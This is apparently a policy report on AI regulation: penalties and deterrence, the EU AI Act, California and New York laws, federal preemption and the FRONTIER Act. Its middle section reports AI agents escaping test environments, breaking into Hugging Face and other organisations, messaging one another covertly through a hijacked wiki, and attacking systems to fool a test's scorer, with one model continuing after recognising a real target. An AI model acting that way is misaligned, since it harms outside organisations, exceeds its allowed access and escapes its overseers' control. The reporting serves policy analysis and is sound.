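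A court might well reject the daily count. New York's social media law sets its penalty "per violation per day", but the RAISE Act's main penalty clause doesn't, which suggests that legislators didn't intend to count by the day. The firm could also argue that a violation is "subsequent" only if it follows a court's finding of an earlier one, so that all 270 violations in a single lawsuit would be first violations. The judge would still have to decide how severe each violation was.

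Other state laws have the same uncertainty. California's unfair competition claim against OpenAI seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK. At that rate, a misleading safety statement would bring a penalty of $2,500 per defendant if a court treated it as one violation, but $2.5 billion if the court counted one violation for each of a million users who relied on it.

### The developer's rights

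In the EU, the Commission investigates the provider, decides whether it broke the law and sets the fine. A court reviews the decision only if the provider challenges it, so the provider's rights before the decision matter a great deal.

The Act borrows its procedural rules for Article 93 orders from an older regulation on product safety (Springlex, 2024). The borrowed article, *Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019), requires the authority to state its exact grounds and tell the company how to appeal. The company must also get at least 10 working days to respond before the decision, unless the matter is too urgent.

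Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply can't exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes. The provider can see the documents cited against it, with other companies' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the whole unredacted file except the authorities' internal documents, but they can't share it with the provider.

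The Commission has five years from the end of the breach to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five-year period, up to a normal limit of ten years. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

American developers have stronger protection before they are penalized. The attorney general must first prove the case in court, and the developer can demand evidence, question witnesses and appeal. New York's law also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else caused the harm. The state agency can impose the daily penalties for not registering without going to court, but it must first give notice and hold a hearing.

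China's Administrative Penalty Law lets a company defend itself before it is penalized, request a hearing in serious cases and challenge the penalty in court. But these rights apply to formal penalties, so a company whose filing stalls for months, or whose managers receive a summons, may have no penalty to contest. Suing would also be risky, because the same regulator controls the company's next launch.

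### What deters a developer

Suppose the same firm could earn an extra 100 million by skipping a round of safety tests and launching a month early. If it cared only about money, the EU's maximum fine would deter it as long as it expected more than about an 8% chance of paying (100 million ÷ 1.2 billion). A single Californian penalty wouldn't deter it even if the firm were certain to pay.

But the Commission is unlikely to impose the maximum fine for a first breach. If the firm expected to pay a tenth of it, 120 million, the chance of being fined would have to exceed 83% to deter it. The AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people and most of the evidence is inside companies, so few developers would think the chance is that high. Better detection would therefore deter developers more than a higher maximum that the Commission rarely imposes.

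Delay weakens a fine only modestly. If the firm discounts future costs by 10% a year, a fine of 120 million that arrives after two years is equivalent to a fine of about 99 million today. The public's exposure to the model during those two years is a bigger problem, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time the Commission decides.

Losing the market is a much greater threat. If a quarter of the firm's turnover came from the EU, a ban on all its models would cost it about 27 million a day in sales, and the lost sales would exceed the maximum fine after 44 days. But a ban would also hurt European companies that rely on the models, so the Commission would hesitate to impose one. A ban on a new model is more credible, because nobody depends on it yet. However, a signatory to the Code can send its model report as late as launch day, which leaves the Commission little time to find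 a breach.

China has solved the timing problem for public chatbots by requiring companies to complete a filing before launch. A company waiting to complete one can lose months of sales without being found to have broken the law. This gives companies a strong reason to meet the filing standard, but the standard mostly tests content.

The best defence of the small American penalties is that they aren't the main sanction. A lawsuit can also expose internal records, damage a company's reputation and help the state win a larger case under another law. Much higher penalties could lead developers to promise even less in their safety frameworks, because these laws penalise them for breaking their own promises. That is a good reason to set minimum standards for the frameworks before raising the penalties for breaking them. It doesn't justify a low penalty for hiding an incident, because the law itself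 requires developers to report incidents, however vague their frameworks are.

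## How regulators responded to the AI agents that escaped testing in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' computers. Both companies had been testing, without the usual safeguards, how well their models could hack. The European Commission sent both companies questions, and California sued OpenAI. Neither authority had a law written for this situation. The EU's AI Act mainly covers models on the market, and California's SB 53 mainly covers what developers publish, promise and report.

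### The escapes

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it to the attack the next day. It publicly disclosed the break-in on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face did.

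Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

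The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, though the company could redact non-public information. Their work didn't cover earlier incidents during training or OpenAI's response. Whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack matters a great deal to regulators, but because of these gaps, most of the public evidence on that question comes from OpenAI.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems belonging to a total of three organisations, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest incidents dated from April. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration at a testing partner had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real, while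 a newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. That may be right, but it doesn't help the company much with a regulator, because Anthropic or its partner could probably have found an open internet connection by checking for one. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, escaped through a software flaw that nobody knew about.

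### The Commission's questions

The Commission could not compel the companies to answer questions when they made these disclosures, because its enforcement powers did not begin until 2 August. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission sent its first requests for information later that month, after hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Those requests dealt mainly with training data and general safety practices rather than the escapes.

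In September, the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about a different case. OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant German wiki for two months and written roughly 18,000 posts there to pass messages to one another, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, and OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks before the company confirmed it. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told reporters that the Commission had seen "many losses of control recently", according to AFP's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site*. He wouldn't say when OpenAI's report arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether the company reported the incident "without undue delay", as Article 55 requires.

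On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, called a meeting of the Scientific Panel and spoke about incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations, according to the Italian technology site Punto Informatico. The same day, dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that Virkkunen had for the first time named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the Commission's requests, and that several Chinese firms had also received them.

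A second round of questions dealt with the escapes themselves. Bloomberg reports that the Commission approached the companies in October, but Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had sent specific questions about the incidents the previous Friday, which would be 6 November (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. According to the French site KultureGeek, it also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments since.

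Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents, but that these reports didn't give the Commission an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. A duty to report incidents can't solve that problem, because a developer can only report what it has noticed. Hugging Face had detected the July attack days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible, and two of the organisations that Claude broke into hadn't noticed the intrusions.

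The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month but might wait until January. Its sources were anonymous, and a spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Some earlier reports, including Punto Informatico's, described the requests as an investigation. Formal proceedings would be more serious than the requests because they could lead to a fine, but opening them wouldn't mean that the Commission had found a breach.

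### Whether the AI Act covers a model in testing

The companies' best defence is the exemption in Articles 2(8) and 3(63) for models in pre-release research and testing. The model that drove most of the attack on Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico in October accepted that the AI Act's rules don't apply during testing, but argued that they do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example. Some lawyers disagree, because they read the Act as covering only models that are already on the market, whether or not a model has escaped.

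The lawyers have the stronger argument about the wording. A provider places a model on the market by making it available there, and a company whose agents escape by accident isn't offering anyone a model. The exception for testing in real-world conditions doesn't fit well either, since it concerns deliberate trials of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. Anthropic's tests took place partly on the real internet, but only by mistake.

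Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, gives the official's view some support. Under the recital, a company's purely internal use of its own model is exempt only if that use doesn't affect people's rights, and models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Agents that steal personal data arguably do affect people's rights. But a recital only helps to interpret the Act's articles and can't create a duty that they leave out.

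The Commission has a stronger argument that doesn't depend on the escape. Under Article 55, a provider of models with systemic risk must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from their "development", as well as from their sale and use. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell advanced models in the EU, so the Commission could treat the escapes as evidence that they neglected this duty. Bloomberg's sources described a similar theory, that the incidents amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

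This theory also has a gap. If a research prototype isn't legally a general-purpose AI model, the risks from developing it don't count as risks from developing a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". TNW's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* makes much the same point about OpenAI's prototype. So the outcome could depend on several facts.

Whether the exemption applies depends partly on whether a model already on the market took part. OpenAI reports that it sells GPT-5.6 commercially and that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol joined the attack. One of these agents ran code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied private data into a public dataset. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market by 8 July, when the agents escaped, OpenAI's tests of it weren't tests "before" release, and the exemption wouldn't cover them.

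OpenAI stresses that the version of GPT-5.6 Sol in the test had reduced safeguards and lacked the filters that customers' versions have. This probably doesn't make it a different model legally, because under the Commission's guidelines a model that its own provider changes is still the same model. OpenAI could more plausibly argue that GPT-5.6 Sol played a minor part, since the prototype's agents did most of the work and one of the GPT-5.6 agents was repeating an attack that had already succeeded.

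Whether the Act covers the prototype, which was the main attacker, may also depend on how OpenAI made it. OpenAI describes it as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI made it by training GPT-5.6 further, the Commission could argue that the two count as one model and that the Act therefore applies to the prototype. That argument fails if OpenAI trained the prototype from scratch.

For Anthropic, the Commission would need to compare the date of each test with the release date of the model involved. The three incidents involved three models (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model), so the exemption could cover one incident but not another.

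The official's theory requires an effect on the EU market, so it matters where the harm occurred. Hugging Face is an American company, so the Commission would presumably have to point to its European users. The wiki has a more obvious link to Europe, but nobody has shown that the takeover did measurable harm.

The dates could also limit a fine. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine began only in August 2026, after the July attack. The companies could argue that the Commission can't fine them for conduct before it had that power. The Commission would have a stronger case over anything they did or failed to do after 2 August, such as leaving a risk assessment out of date or answering its questions incompletely.

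The research exemption fits badly with the rest of the EU's system. The Code of Practice calls for providers to test what their models can do with as few safeguards as possible, and those tests are now among the most dangerous things a developer does. If the lawyers are right, the Act regulates the results of such a test but not whether the developer keeps the model contained during it. A narrow duty to contain dangerous tests and report escapes, whether or not the model is on the market, would close this gap. There is good reason to keep the rest of research exempt, because developers would run fewer experiments if each one brought the full set of duties for a product.

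### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, after an investigation that included a subpoena. The lawsuit relies on general laws that apply whether or not a company has released a product.

The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to IBTimes UK, the state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the benefits of careless tests do not justify putting so many outsiders at risk.

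The complaint covers more than Hugging Face. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though not all of these incidents were cyberattacks and some may have been minor. Virkkunen was still asking for this kind of total in November, which suggests that an authority learns more by asking a developer for a full count than by collecting individual reports. The state also alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June. Bonta's office says OpenAI still hasn't answered detailed questions about the attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

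The state calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable", and much of the best public evidence for this comes from OpenAI's own report:

- On 26 May, agents reached the internet through a flaw in an internal software service. Around that time, an internal team saw agents going online without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents moving around the research network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
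- On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the internal service. OpenAI took it offline and removed the agents' access.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. The agents were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI has a partial defence. It closed the hole it found in early July, and the agents then got out through a different one. The managers who handled the July problem also didn't realise that agents were using an improvised message board. But another team had seen agents using one in May, so warnings weren't reaching the people who needed them. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

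OpenAI also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of the ordinary ChatGPT product, according to CyberScoop. This could help either side. It is reassuring for customers, but the state can reply that OpenAI already had effective protections and chose to test dangerous models without them, in an environment that had leaked before.

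Neither claim is based on SB 53, although the law was written for companies like OpenAI. One likely reason is that letting an agent escape doesn't in itself breach the law. Others are that a penalty for violating a safety framework would depend on the framework's exact wording, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, and that the penalty clause doesn't provide for court orders to change how a company works.

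A proven breach of SB 53 could still strengthen the first claim, because the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices lets the state rely on breaches of other laws. The safety documents that SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish could also be evidence of what the company promised.

The state is seeking injunctions, the return of money gained through the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. An injunction could matter much more. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of its models' reasoning. It can abandon these measures at any time unless a court orders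 it to keep them.

OpenAI says it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" since July to understand and fix the problem and will keep working with the attorney general, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. It objects that the lawsuit singles it out for an industry-wide problem. That is a fair point about policy, since one lawsuit can't set rules for a whole industry, but it is a weaker legal defence because a company isn't excused from an unfair practice just because its rivals do the same.

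The nuisance claim looks harder to win. The known victims are mostly particular organisations whose systems the agents entered, so OpenAI can argue that this is a matter between it and them rather than an injury to the public. It can also argue that it runs these tests to make its models safer. The state answers that it objects to poor containment, not to testing. No court has yet ruled on any of this.

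### Other states, Washington and Beijing

States without an AI safety law can also act under general law. In August, 15 attorneys general demanded more information from OpenAI, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July, which is wrong if that means a public release. Whether the model was publicly released matters little under consumer law, but it could decide the case in the EU.

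States had already used these laws against OpenAI for other reasons. In June, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs sued OpenAI under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices over ChatGPT's effects on users, including minors. Florida also calls ChatGPT a public nuisance and wants to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable.

These laws are flexible, but they work mostly after something has gone wrong, and developers can't learn from them in advance how secure a test environment has to be. They may also discourage openness. OpenAI published a detailed account of its mistakes, and California can now use it in court. A less open company would have given the state less evidence, which is a reason to make such reports compulsory.

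Tech Policy Press reported that lawmakers in Washington proposed requiring developers to build in a "kill switch", a way to suspend or shut down a model that poses a severe risk. California's vetoed SB 1047 contained a similar requirement. But OpenAI could already stop its tests, and did so once it understood what was happening. In June, its staff had seen an alert and decided not to stop them. A kill switch would have helped only if the law also specified when to use it.

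Federal testing wouldn't have covered the main attacker either, because it was a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. The voluntary tests under President Trump's June order and the compulsory reviews in the House bill both take place before a release.

Chinese authorities have so far responded with warnings that created no legal duty, such as Wang Lihong's call for vigilance in September. The third version of TC260's governance framework, published two weeks later, created no legal duty either. It may not have been a response to the escapes, since TC260 has published a version every September since 2024. The planned mandatory standard on agent safety could go further, but China's rules for generative AI services still don't apply to models that a company tests only internally.

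## Federal preemption of American state laws

The binding American duties on frontier AI come from California, New York and Illinois because Congress has not passed its own law on the subject. Congress could remove these duties through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. It has preempted state law in other industries. When Congress deregulated the airlines, it barred states from regulating fares and routes, and the Clean Air Act largely stops states from setting their own emissions limits for new vehicles, as Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains.

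In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz led an effort to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to drop the proposal. President Trump then tried to achieve much of the same result without Congress.

### What the December 2025 order can do

An executive order instructs federal agencies and can't cancel a state law, so the order that Trump signed on 11 December 2025 works through lawsuits and money. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that the order told several agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws, and to consider withholding grants from states that have them. States with such laws would lose access to part of a federal broadband programme.

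The order also created the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. Attorney General Pam Bondi announced it to staff on 9 January 2026. Her memo, described in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, lists three grounds: that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations override it, or that it is otherwise illegal. The second ground is weak against the frontier safety laws because there are hardly any federal regulations on frontier models for them to conflict with.

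The federal government does not appear to have sued over any of the three frontier safety laws. Its one known case against a state AI law concerned a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems in areas such as hiring and healthcare. xAI sued Colorado on 9 April, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), the department argued only that the law violated equal protection by pushing companies to discriminate by race, sex or religion. That argument would be of little use against SB 53, which doesn't deal with discrimination. Colorado replaced its law in May before any court ruled, so the case set no precedent.

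In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A policy statement would not oblige a court to accept the agency's view.

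So far, political pressure seems to have achieved more than legal action. In February, the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier safety bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Such pressure is less likely to work in California, New York or Illinois, which have Democratic governors.

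### The constitutional arguments

A company could also challenge a state law in court without the task force's help. xAI's complaint against Colorado shows the two arguments a frontier developer would most likely use.

One of xAI's objections to Colorado's AI law concerns interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against outside businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily. xAI argued that Colorado was regulating conduct in other states, because its law applied to any AI system that affected even one Colorado resident. It also argued that a developer might have to retrain a model for the whole country, and that this burden would clearly outweigh the local benefits.

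California could reply that in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to strike down a state law merely because it affected business practices elsewhere. SB 53 treats Californian and outside developers alike. Its burden is also much lighter than the one xAI described, because developers must publish and follow a plan they write themselves but need not retrain their models. The benefit, a lower risk of a disaster with more than 50 casualties, isn't trivial or purely local. The interstate-commerce argument therefore looks weak against the frontier laws.

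The compelled-speech argument is more serious. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, and xAI objected both to having to change its chatbot's answers and to the law's disclosure requirements. A frontier developer could argue that SB 53 makes it publish opinions on a contested subject, how dangerous its products are. It could cite *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law requiring social networks to report how they moderate content such as hate speech.

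The states could answer that, under the 1985 case *Zauderer*, courts allow them to make companies disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their own products. A model's release date and test results fit that description well. A judgement that a risk is "catastrophic" fits it less well, although the developer chooses its own thresholds and wording. Confidential incident reports should be easier to defend than public frameworks, because they give a regulator facts about an event without making the company say anything publicly.

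A federal statute would end the commerce argument, since Congress may regulate interstate trade, but the speech argument would remain because the First Amendment also binds Congress.

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

The leading federal proposal comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. On 4 June 2026 they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. They later split it into several bills and introduced the one on severe risks, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July.

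Some later accounts confuse the June draft with the bill as introduced. For example, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that on 1 December Fiefia criticised a three-year preemption provision in the FRONTIER Act. The three-year limit was in the June draft, but the bill as introduced has no time limit.

The table compares the draft with the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its description of the draft comes from Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

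| | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer | CAISI, with $300 million over three years | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Outside checks | Licensed auditors every six months | Yearly compliance audit for large developers; licensed assessment at least every six months for very large ones |
| First incident report | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Usual maximum penalty | $1 million per violation per day | The same |
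| Whistleblower protections | Yes | None |
| State laws displaced | Those that specifically regulate AI development | Those on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting |
| Duration of preemption | Three years | Permanent |

The bill doesn't mention CAISI, the testing centre that the draft would have written into law. The draft would also have given the centre $300 million, about ten times its current yearly budget.

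### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The bill copies California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word and uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. It sorts developers by revenue and spending over the previous three years. A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large one has more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. The $50 million revenue threshold would cover well-funded companies that California's test misses.

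As in California, large developers would have to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. If those requirements included specific tests and limits, a vague framework would no longer be enough.

The bill also defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the state laws do. Theft of a frontier model's weights or loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. The bill doesn't define loss of control, but if the takeover that OpenAI's staff found on 5 July 2026 counted, a report would have been due under the bill by 8 July, the day the agents got out again.

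The bill counts each day of a violation separately, while the state laws leave open how to count violations. If a firm left a promised filter off three models for 90 days, the maximum penalty would be $90 million if a court treated this as one broken promise, or $270 million if it counted each model. State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and to sue for these penalties themselves.

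Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the Under Secretary licenses. The yearly audit asks whether a developer has followed its framework, while the IVO asks whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. An assessment would work as follows:

1. The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, with any corrections it recommends.
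2. The developer has 14 days to say what it has done or will do about them.
3. The IVO has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion, and publishes a redacted version of the report.

An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had found the problem and recommended a suitable fix. This gives the IVO a reason to be strict with the company that pays it. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises this design in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* because the IVOs' methods can change with the technology, without a new law each time.

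The bill treats safeguards as good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that expects its model to cure diseases could use this test to justify considerable danger. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects that the bill leaves the decision to release a risky model with companies that have a strong incentive to release it. The bill's text supports this objection, because a developer must respond to an IVO's recommendations, but the penalty clause doesn't clearly punish one that responds without changing anything.

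The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an "imminent" catastrophic risk. In an urgent case, the Secretary could issue a provisional order without warning the developer, which would last up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days and could be renewed if the danger continued. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

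The power extends to internal use, so it would cover a research prototype like the one that attacked Hugging Face, which the EU's AI Act may not cover. But the same high threshold of casualties or damage applies, so the Secretary might not have been able to use the power in that case.

### What would happen to the state laws

As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in its three areas. The ban also covers enforcing laws, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois acts as its targets. Both points weaken the argument California could make that SB 53's obligations aren't new because they have applied since January 2026.

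States would keep laws that apply to businesses generally, so California's case against OpenAI, which relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law, could probably continue. SB 53's whistleblower protections might also survive, because they don't clearly belong to any of the three areas. This would matter because the bill has no such protections of its own. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, points out that an employee could report an incident to the Under Secretary, but the bill would not protect them from being fired for it.

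The bill would also leave gaps. The preemption clause has no start date, so it would presumably apply at once, while developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. The clause on incident reports covers any AI model, not just frontier models, so a state apparently couldn't require reports from a developer below the threshold of 10^26 operations, even though the bill doesn't require any from them. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it.

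Trahan is now rewriting the bill. Her 19 November outline would use "floor preemption", which displaces weaker state laws but leaves more protective ones in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits where AI systems help build new models. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

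A federal floor is hard to apply to a law like SB 53, which is weaker than the July bill on incident reports but stronger on whistleblower protections. If courts compared the laws as a whole, they would have to decide which difference matters more. Comparing them one provision at a time would be easier and would probably preserve more of the state rules.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has been circulating its own bill, which Politico published in October. Like the FRONTIER Act, it includes safety plans, incident reports and outside evaluators, but it differs on how the government could stop a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could act, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary acts first and a court normally reviews the order only once it is final.

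A judge's approval may take too long in an emergency, but an official with a grudge against a company could misuse the faster power. Anthropic, which has been in a dispute with the administration, has some reason to worry about this. In June, US export controls forced it to halt access to two of its models for more than two weeks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Both bills would stop other federal agencies from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

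Anthropic's draft would also override state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that it has stronger preemption and weaker enforcement than the FRONTIER Act. He quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who considers the bill reasonable but says it gives almost no rule-making power. That is a serious omission if the bill also stops states from filling the gaps. Anthropic has since said it will rewrite the wording on state laws because it wasn't precise enough, according to The Next Web.

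### One national rule or several

The case for a single federal rule rests partly on cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government by 2035. But $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the figure depends on the group's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes.

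These numbers are also weak evidence about frontier safety, because most state AI bills deal with other matters, such as deepfakes and hiring. Only three states have frontier safety laws, and the main duties in those laws fall on large developers, which have the resources to meet the shortest of the three deadlines.

A better argument for preemption is that the danger is national. An engineered virus would spread across state borders, and a developer can't easily train one model for California and another for Texas. Lawfare treats the development of AI as a national matter and its use as often local. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. The federal government also has classified intelligence and weapons experts that no state can match.

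Opponents reply that states acted because Congress didn't. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, wrote in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025) that there was no evidence that AI companies were unable to comply with existing laws. He wants Congress to match the strongest state protections instead of removing them. In June, 203 state lawmakers warned that the industry would use the draft's preemption clause to challenge other state laws in court. If preemption is permanent, a later administration could also weaken the federal rules or leave them unenforced, and states could not replace them.

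Whether preemption would improve safety depends on what Congress offers in return. The Institute for Law & AI opposed the June draft but said that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. The July bill moved partway towards that, and Bullock called it the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. The bill's minimum requirements and emergency orders would probably do more for safety than the three state laws do now. A federal floor, which states could exceed, would secure those gains without relying entirely on one federal office.

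### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. When they take control in January, any bill that the current Congress hasn't passed will lapse and have to be reintroduced. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a possible floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

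The sweeping preemption that the White House wants is much less likely under the new majority, but the majority can't easily pass a strong federal law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Trump could also veto a bill that leaves stronger state laws in place. His March 2026 legislative framework calls for Congress to preempt burdensome state laws and opposes a new federal AI rule-making body (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

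Some Republicans may be willing to work with Democrats. Senate Majority Leader John Thune has drafted a bill on catastrophic risks with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and the Republican Celeste Maloy has outlined another House bill with two Democrats. Some conservatives also dislike preemption. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

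The states have less reason to wait. Democrats also gained six governorships and full control of six more state governments, and Fiefia plans to bring his Utah bill back. Analysts at a May event covered by Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) warned that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because each new state law gives it more to displace. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, before the new Congress meets.

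## How each jurisdiction's rules reach foreign developers

Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so the EU is mainly regulating firms based somewhere else. American states and China face a smaller version of the same problem. A law can reach a firm abroad only if something connects the firm to the territory, and AI laws use four kinds of connection:

| Connection | A rule that uses it | Example |
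|---|---|---|
| Supply to people in the territory | EU AI Act; China's 2023 measures | An American firm sells access to a model in France |
| Work in the territory, often through a subsidiary | New York's RAISE Act | A Chinese firm trains part of a model at a New York office |
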